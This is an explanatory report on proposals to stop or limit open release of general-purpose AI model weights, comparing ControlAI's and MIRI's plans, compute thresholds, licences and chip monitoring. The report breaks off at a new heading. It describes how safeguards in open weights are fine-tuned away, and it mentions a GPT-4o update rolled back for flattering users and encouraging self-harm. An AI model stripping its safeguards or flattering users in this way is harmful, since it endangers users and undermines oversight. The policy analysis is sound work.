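# Proposals to Stop the Open Release of General-Purpose AI Models

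## What would it mean to allow no open release of general-purpose models?

Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of their strongest models, and Alibaba publishes those of many of its models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models private and sell access to them. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open release in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

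Several plans written since 2024 would go further than Washington was willing to. They are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would end the open release of general-purpose models or allow it only far below the level of the strongest systems. A general-purpose model performs a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody specifically trained it for. These models make up the general tier, as distinct from narrow models for a single field or task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

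Few of these proposals are meant to abolish open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay on the politics of the issue, describes most AI safety organisations as quietly neutral. A few have proposed policies that would end open models, and they treat that loss as collateral damage. The plans therefore often contain no sentence against publishing weights, and readers have to infer the effect on open release from rules about other things, such as the size of training runs or the ability to switch a model off.

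### The basic terms

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in autumn 2026. The model has a trillion of them, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

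The term "open-weight" implies less openness than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers share the weights but withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This distinction hardly matters for proposals to stop open release, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

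The alternative to open release is access through a service. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in text and get text back, usually through an API (a programming interface). They usually pay per token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The developer can monitor how people use the model, block a customer, and patch or withdraw the model.

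Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (January 2026).

Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Mistral improved on the preview of Large 4 with three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Anyone who has a model's weights can post-train it too.

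In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek used this method to fine-tune six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that it had curated with its R1 model. The smaller models gained more reasoning ability than their own training compute would suggest, so a rule based on training compute could underestimate what such models can do.

Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, costs little compared with training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated cyberattack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that such an attempt costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro.

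### Why open release is hard to undo

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases, noting that OpenAI could not roll back the second release in the same way and that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can make a model harder to get by taking it down, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

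People also make variants of the copies. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds et al., 2026), the autumn report from the main site for sharing models, gives a lower figure of over 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). On either count, Alibaba could not find everyone who holds a copy.

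The other problem is that some safeguards sit outside the model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. A person who runs the weights on a private machine leaves these out. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful requests on three standard tests, and warns in the same announcement that the protections on its own service do not extend to people who host the model themselves.

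Other safeguards are built into the weights. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI says that anyone with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make removing them more laborious. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to a harmless purpose, as Özcan and colleagues note, and standard evaluations often miss the change.

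The claim that safeguards can be trained away has a partial exception. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and later users cannot unlock it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks and held up better under tampering than refusal training does. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and they leave open whether it can work at all where the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computer systems. The claim is therefore well supported for refusals but less settled for knowledge that a model never had. There is no comparable exception to the claim that nobody can recall the copies.

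Licence terms don't fill the gap. Meta's licences prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this as an example of how little such terms can do.

### Three rules that can end open release

Suppose a company has designed a general-purpose model called Heron, which will take 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as gpt-oss-120b took. The company wants to both sell access to Heron and publish its weights.

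Under a *release ban*, the law forbids publishing the weights of a class of models that people may still train and use. If the ban covers general-purpose models, the company can train Heron, improve it and sell access to it, but cannot publish its weights. Most of the difficulty is in defining the class, since the company might insist that Heron is a narrow tool for programmers.

A *training cap* is a limit on training compute above which nobody may train a model, open or closed. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the company may not train Heron, though it may train a smaller version and publish that. If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the company may train Heron and immediately publish the weights online, unless another rule prevents it. How much a cap restricts open models therefore depends on where it is set.

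A *release condition* is a duty that the developer must meet before or during deployment. For example, a law might require every developer to be able to shut down all running copies of its model within an hour of an official order. If the company offers Heron only as a service, it can comply by turning off its servers. It could not comply once the weights were public, so the law would prohibit publishing them even without an explicit rule about weights.

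Other conditions are less absolute. The law might require a safety case, which is a documented argument, reviewed by an authority, that a system's risk is below a set level. An open Heron could pass in principle, but the argument would have to cover whatever strangers might turn it into by fine-tuning, for as long as copies survive. That is much harder than making the case for a model kept on the company's own servers. It may still be easy for a weak model, but it might be impossible for one that can break into well-defended networks. If so, the condition would in effect ban the open release of strong models but not weak ones.

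### The three main plans

In October 2024, the London-based campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The paper proposes preventing superintelligence for twenty years by prohibiting certain dangerous capabilities and licensing advanced models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published two draft treaties in 2025. The first came out in September to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, was longer and followed in November. Both would have states limit the size of training runs and bring AI chips under international monitoring.

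Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He proposes using compute limits, liability and safety requirements to stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while still allowing AI that serves as a tool.

The phrase "no open general models" fits some of these plans better than others. MIRI's November draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and under that rule Moonshot could not have trained Kimi K2.5. Aguirre's cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, about 170 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, so the other rules in his plan would have to be what prevents the open release of general-purpose models. ControlAI's plan works largely through licences, so whether it would allow open release depends on which licence conditions a published model could meet.

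Even a low cap on training compute would still allow some open general-purpose models, and developers can now build more capable models with the same amount of compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126. Kimi K2.5 scored about 148 with just over a quarter of the training compute. If that trend continues, the open models allowed under a fixed cap will get better every year.

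### How strong open models are now

The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks it first among open models overall. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads open models on Epoch AI's cyber index, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are close competitors. The strongest open models from outside China are two recent releases, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Ergo came out on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it first among American open models.

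Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags behind the closed frontier by how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months on some benchmarks.

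The newest figures are Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index built for comparisons over time, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. Amazon Ergo scored 323, a level first reached 177 days before. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it rose to 93 only because no better open model appeared in the meantime. A lag figure therefore depends a good deal on when it is measured. Raschka's lags at release are easier to compare, and they show no steady narrowing: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

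All of these numbers are probably somewhat too favourable to open models if developers have trained them to do well on the public tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind one widely used index, recently rebuilt it so that labs cannot train on most of the questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own evaluations, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap even larger.

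Cyber ability is the clearest case of open release giving strangers a dangerous skill. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in this area by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and on it GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and says its setup probably understates the open models' abilities slightly.

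AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next evaluation supported that caution. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their two figures are not reliable evidence that the gap closed and then reopened.

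A lag measures only how far open models are behind the leader, not what they can do. Later in October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working one-click attacks. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

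## What does ControlAI's A Narrow Path permit and forbid?

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause human extinction and proposes a three-phase plan to prevent this for at least 20 years, without one country imposing the solution on the rest. In Phase 0, Safety, individual countries pass laws and set up institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not undo the national measures. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can eventually build transformative AI and stay in control of it.

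Whether *A Narrow Path* permits open release depends mainly on the national rules in its Phase 0. ControlAI proposed a version of these rules to the US government in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, submitted in March 2025 to the consultation on the American AI Action Plan. It also wrote briefs for lawmakers elsewhere. The brief meant for any country, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, has the same licences and thresholds as the US submission.

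The submission's reasons mostly concern what an AI system might do by itself. In March 2025, ControlAI thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, might be only two to four years away. It expected AI companies to hand much of their research to these systems, after which no company or country would be in control. On this view, a superintelligence kept in a private laboratory is as dangerous as one that anybody can download. That may be why the rules mostly cover who may develop a system and what it can do, rather than how the developer distributes it.

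ControlAI wants to permit a good deal of AI. It describes "tool" or "narrow" systems as safe to build and useful for cancer research, economic growth and national security.

### The four prohibitions

ControlAI wants a national regulator to enforce four prohibitions. These would apply even to models too small to need a licence, which include many open models.

**Superintelligence.** ControlAI would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The submission contains no test for this and does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best experts. Read literally, the prohibition does not cover a system that only equals people, even though ControlAI argues in the same document that building AGI would severely endanger national and global security. Such a system would be forbidden only if it broke one of the other prohibitions. No open model is yet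 substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, so this rule alone would not stop any current release.

*A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems from breaking out of the environment their operators have designated for them. It would also forbid them from accessing outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the degree or scope of access unsafe by design. The second rule could cover a lot of ordinary software, since an assistant that searches the web or sends email is using outside networks.

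ControlAI adds in brackets that the rule ensures that models "do not pose cybersecurity threats", which is a much broader aim than keeping a model in its environment. In Epoch AI's tests, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks. A model that writes an attack for its user has not left its environment, so the main sentence arguably does not cover it, but the aim in brackets clearly does. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's programme for getting its policies into law, supports the broader reading because it lists hacking, along with automated AI research, among the precursors of superintelligence to prohibit.

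**AIs improving AIs.** ControlAI would bar AI from building or upgrading other AI, especially systems "not directly written by humans". This is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one, but the wording is much broader. For example, DeepSeek seems to have used one AI system to improve others when it distilled R1 into six smaller models with examples that R1 had helped to produce.

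This prohibition drew the most criticism when ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* on an online forum. One reader argued that it would address few additional threats, and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation, and not to AI or other code written by humans, so it does not affect most harmless software. Another reader pointed out that the weights of ChatGPT also come from optimisation, so the definition covers nearly all of the AI systems that people find useful today.

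A Narrow Path's definition of a "found system" exempts most software but covers almost all general-purpose models. A company could still sell access to a found system, but it would have to prevent customers from using it to build another one. It could try to do that by monitoring use and banning accounts, but those measures do not work on a model that customers run themselves.

**Unbounded AIs.** A Narrow Path would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system without a robust safety case about its capabilities of concern. In its brief for any country, ControlAI defines a safety case as robust arguments that the AI won't use those capabilities, which include unauthorised replication, environmental breakout and autonomous self-improvement.

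This is probably the strictest of the four rules. It covers development as well as deployment, so a company would have to argue that a system is safe before it had a finished system to test. In the submission, ControlAI gives no example of an argument that would pass, and it states that no one knows how to understand AGI or make it loyal. If so, nobody could currently write an honest safety case for a system near that level, and the rule would amount to a ban on building one. The science planned for Phase 2 is supposed to supply this knowledge.

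### The three licences

On top of the prohibitions, ControlAI proposes three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Submit detailed plans for managing the risks of development and deployment, including shutdown procedures for systems that pose unacceptable risk |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Track their hardware and verify who their customers are |
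| Application | Developers who build applications on a licensed model | Declare the purposes and sectors the application is for, and keep modified models within the safety rules |

The 10²⁵ figure is the total number of operations in a training run, and a company may exceed it with the regulator's approval. The 10¹⁷ figure is a speed in operations per second. About 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips reach it at the numerical precision commonly used in training. A data centre running constantly at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore apply to data centres much too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and the regulator would learn who owns and rents the hardware long before anyone could use it for a very large training run.

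The application licence is partly meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model, getting it approved for one narrow use in one sector, and then letting people use it for everything else. ControlAI would therefore require developers to declare every purpose. A new application would get automatic approval if it is substantially similar to an already licensed one and has no significant upgrade in capability, but it would still need any approvals its sector requires.

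ControlAI mentions two triggers for oversight: compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". It gives a number only for compute. The submission does not name a benchmark or a score, and leaves such details to an AI Safety Board, which would set the thresholds and decide which capabilities require a licence.

The benchmarks matter because a compute threshold alone would have required a training licence for GPT-4 but not for Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought this was the plan's main weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. The objection would seem correct about the licences if they had no capability test. It applies less to the prohibitions, which hold at any level of compute, but the regulator could enforce them against a small model only after noticing a violation.

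In the United States, the regulator would be an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce, built from the AI Safety Institute. ControlAI suggests a panel of commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with neither party holding more than a bare majority of seats. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the agency. ControlAI's UK version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives the role to the AI Security Institute, which currently has no regulatory powers.

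### Duties that a published model could not meet

The American submission and the briefs for the UK and for countries in general do not mention open-source or open-weight models. They contain no ban on release, but their other rules create several obstacles to publishing a model.

The AI Safety Board could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model or application. In its brief for any country, ControlAI would also let the regulator prosecute a developer that breaks a prohibition, revoke its licences and delete its AI systems. If the developer has published the weights, none of these powers would reach the copies that other people hold.

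*A Narrow Path* also includes a kill switch. One reader worried that a developer or cloud provider might hesitate to use it, because shutting down a model would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. They also wondered whether ControlAI already intended this with its "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms", which are controls built into chips. For an open model, chip controls would be the only kill switch that could work, because the developer has no connection to the copies. Every chip capable of running the model would need these controls, including chips that people already own.

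Monitoring would be almost as difficult. ControlAI wants licensing to ensure that models are safe before, during and after development, and wants security standards for how developers monitor them. The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it. The compute licence would not help much either. An open model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, fits on two servers with eight H100s each at one byte per parameter. Those 16 chips have about a sixth of the computing speed at which a data centre needs a licence. Anyone who owned them could run the model without a compute licence or an identity check by a provider.

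The application licence depends on somebody knowing what each copy of a model is for. If the weights of a licensed model were public, most reputable businesses that built products on it would presumably apply for a licence, but a hobbyist who fine-tuned it at home might not. Automatic approval would help with derivatives that differ little from the original, but a regulator could not rely on the makers of dangerous derivatives to apply.

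The safety case leaves more room for argument. The developer of a closed model can argue that refusal training, filters and monitoring will keep the model from doing dangerous things it is capable of. The developer of an open model can't count on these safeguards, so it would have to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability and that cheap fine-tuning wouldn't add it. That is plausible for a weak model, and perhaps for one whose developer left the relevant material out of the training data, but not for a strong general-purpose model that is good at programming, because hacking and AI research consist mostly of programming.

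Openness therefore matters most for models of middling ability. A very weak model would meet the requirement whether or not it was released openly, and a model close to AGI would fail it either way, given how little ControlAI says anyone understands such systems. Between them are models that a company could safely offer as a service but not safely publish. For these, the requirement works as a release condition that open developers cannot meet. The regulator would decide where this middle range begins and ends.

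A lenient regulator could allow more. For instance, the training licence requires shutdown procedures for systems that pose unacceptable risk, and a developer might argue that its model poses no such risk, so the procedures need not reach the public copies. The submission's wording doesn't settle this, but an agency founded to prevent extinction seems unlikely to accept a shutdown procedure that doesn't work on those copies.

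### One general and one narrow model

Heron, the imaginary general-purpose model from the previous section, takes 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, half the threshold for a training licence. Training it in two months requires computers that perform nearly 10¹⁸ operations per second, about ten times the threshold for a compute licence. The developer must therefore use a licensed data centre, whose owner must check who the developer is. Without a training licence, Heron is not a "licensed model", so the application licence does not seem to apply to products built on it.

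The four prohibitions could allow the company to sell access to Heron but not to publish it, even though no rule mentions publishing. Suppose Heron is about as good as Kimi K2.5, and can write useful code, operate a web browser and help to train other models. If the company keeps the weights, it can restrict Heron's access to outside networks, refuse to let customers use it for AI research, and build a safety case around those controls that might well satisfy the regulator. If the company wants to publish Heron, it has to show that strangers could not fine-tune the model and then use it in the ways those controls prevent, and it probably can't.

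The company's next model, Heron 2, takes 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train. At that scale, the company also needs a training licence, with plans for shutdown, and everyone who builds on Heron 2 needs an application licence. Publishing the model would break nearly every duty in the scheme or require a loose reading of it. There are more obstacles to publishing Heron 2 than the smaller model, which was already unlikely to be published.

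A narrow model faces far fewer restrictions. Suppose a university uses 10²³ FLOP to train a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A data centre at the compute threshold, running at full speed, could do this in under 12 days, so a university with slightly fewer chips could train the model in slightly more time without a licence of any kind. The model outputs the positions of atoms. It doesn't use networks or develop other AI systems, and it is useless at general tasks.

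The university would still need a safety case, because ControlAI does not exempt narrow systems from the prohibition on unbounded AIs. But the case could be short, and it would still hold after publication because it rests on what the model cannot do, so the university could probably publish the weights. The capabilities ControlAI lists involve AI escaping, copying itself or improving itself, so its prohibitions do not obviously cover a biological model that could help someone design a toxin.

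Most disputes would be over models between these two. For example, a company might train a model only on code and call it narrow. That label would do little to exempt the model from ControlAI's prohibitions, because a model that only writes code could still be good at hacking or at developing other AI systems.

### Foreign developers and ControlAI's campaign

A national licence binds only developers within the country's reach. If the United States adopted these rules alone, Moonshot could still train models in China and publish them, and Americans could download them. An American company that deployed such a model would need a safety case for it. The submission does not explain how the application licence would treat a foreign model that was large enough to need a training licence but never got one.

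ControlAI hoped that the Trump administration would negotiate an international deal. Other countries, such as the UK, France and China, would accept American standards for reducing risk, impose equivalent regulations on their own companies and governments, and help pay for security and research. *A Narrow Path* places this work in Phase 1 and also includes an international body called GUARD. One reader interpreted the core idea as an international Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and API subscriptions. If that reading is right, the most capable general-purpose models would eventually come from a single institution, which would have little reason to publish their weights.

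ControlAI has since begun campaigning for rules, and says in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has drafted bills for the UK and the US. The plan's policies start with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, and include a requirement that companies, before running an AI, demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities. A closed model is usually run by its developer, which would make the demonstration. But thousands of companies could download an open model's weights, and each would have to make the demonstration for its own copy. A requirement that applied only to companies would not cover private individuals, unless the law also held the original developer responsible for what they do.

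## What do MIRI's 2025 treaty drafts permit and forbid?

MIRI would start with a treaty, whereas ControlAI would start with national laws and add international bodies later. MIRI thinks a country that stops alone would gain very little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China and lasting decades if necessary. People could keep using existing AI.

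This November draft shares much of its wording with the September one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters offer both texts as examples for governments to rework and call the numbers best guesses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented the November paper again at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, with the same figures for training and chips.

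Both drafts define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the drafts also require governments to assume that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This assumption matters because both drafts let states respond to such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

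### The limits on training

The two drafts divide new training runs at the same points. These are the November rules:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run in advance, US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train without reporting or approval |

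A training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must count the operations they perform or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they can't reduce the total by switching precision. Both drafts also cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, mainly to prevent large improvements to models that predate the treaty.

Heron, the imaginary general-purpose model, takes 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the cap. Suppose the company trains a smaller version instead, Heron Mini, at 5×10²³ FLOP. Under the November draft, the company's government must first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, and include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods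 on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Training can't start until both countries' inspectors have approved it in writing.

During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also ask for the final model and test it.

The whitelist limits how much capability a developer can get out of a permitted amount of compute. It also helps inspectors detect illegal research, since an unfamiliar technique in the training code is evidence of such research. The technical body might also have to keep distillation off the list, because otherwise a developer could use a much stronger old model to teach Heron Mini and stay under the cap. Generating training examples with an existing model is inference, so the compute for it would not seem to count towards the new model's total.

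The September draft has the same thresholds but no whitelist, and it differs in several other ways:

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, with five permanent seats and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Approval of runs in the middle band | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, though the agency can extend the period | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
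| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with the United States and China |
| Exceptions for safe uses | Two-thirds of the council must agree | The technical body decides, subject to a council veto |

Under the November draft, a French company such as Mistral would need permission from both the United States and China for any model above 10²² FLOP, and would have to open its data and code to inspection. The draft doesn't list the grounds on which an inspector may refuse. France could complain to a council, but the council's only initial members would be the same two countries that made the decision. The drafters say this arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and that a small council can act faster. It would also give each of the two countries a way to hold back a competitor.

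Neither draft automatically exempts narrow models. Both define AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. According to the notes to the November draft, this may be too broad, since it shouldn't cover spellcheckers or image recognition. The technical body may instead grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the middle band.

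The university's protein model from the previous section takes 10²³ FLOP to train. Under ControlAI's plan, the university could train it without a licence if it used a small enough data centre. Under MIRI's drafts, it would have to report the run and wait for approval, even if an exception made approval likely. But the exceptions would also allow a much larger protein model, while the cap would still apply to every general-purpose model.

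### Why the thresholds are so low

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute as a proxy. They want to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require much more invasive monitoring.

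MIRI set the cap a little below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, some of which took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. It did not expect models trained under the cap with the algorithms of that time to be dangerous, and it wanted a margin to allow for better algorithms. An earlier arms treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, also set limits below existing levels, requiring the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

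The lower threshold is set at 10²² FLOP because models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much by accident. Training runs between the two thresholds also show the technical body what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, so that it can lower the limits if algorithms improve despite the research restrictions.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held, training at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as 4×10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025, which is more than some near-frontier models of that time had used. If the trend then continued for a little over four years, a developer could do with 10²² FLOP, without needing permission, what had required 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026.

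That is a rough extrapolation, but the paper also warns that models trained at the cap will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. The 2026 conference version repeats the warning without lowering the cap. If the drafters meant the cap to keep new models safely behind the mid-2025 frontier, governments adopting it today would need either a lower cap or a whitelist that excludes the newest methods.

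The drafts let the Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The September draft requires a majority of the council members present and voting, while under the November draft the United States or China could veto approval. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but the same veto could stop the council from keeping a stricter cap when algorithms improve.

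A cap on training compute also leaves some sources of capability unrestricted, such as how long a finished model reasons before answering. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length, were an early sign that developers can gain capability by using more compute for inference.

### The rule about chips

A developer that wanted to ignore these limits would need many chips. Both drafts therefore require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster to put them in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor their use. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their hardware and use it for permitted purposes, such as running old models. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate clusters above this size.

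The number 16 follows fairly directly from the training thresholds. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves half of the theoretical speed, which they consider optimistic but realistic. Sixteen chips then perform:

16 × (1.98×10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58×10¹⁶ FLOP per second

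At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The same calculation for other clusters shows how quickly a large one could break the rules:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
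| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The chip rule protects the cap much better than it protects the middle band. Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could run them for a year and reach 5×10²³ FLOP, the training compute of Heron Mini. Doing this without a report would be illegal, but no inspector would be present to notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people could feasibly cross the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but say that reaching the cap would be "somewhat impractical".

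A lower limit would close more of this gap but would be harder to enforce, since small clusters are difficult to find. According to the paper, governments might later have to reduce the limit to eight H100-equivalents. According to a footnote in the September draft, 16 is already twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, though the drafters think it is probably still safe for some time.

Splitting up the chips would not legally avoid the limit, because the definition of a cluster includes any chips that people network to perform a workload together. If ten volunteers with 16 chips each trained one model over the internet, their chips would count as a single cluster of 160. Such a group could be hard to detect, however. ControlAI's proposed compute licence starts at about 100 H100s, roughly six times MIRI's limit, and would require hardware tracking and customer checks rather than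 the continuous inspection MIRI proposes.

### The restrictions on research

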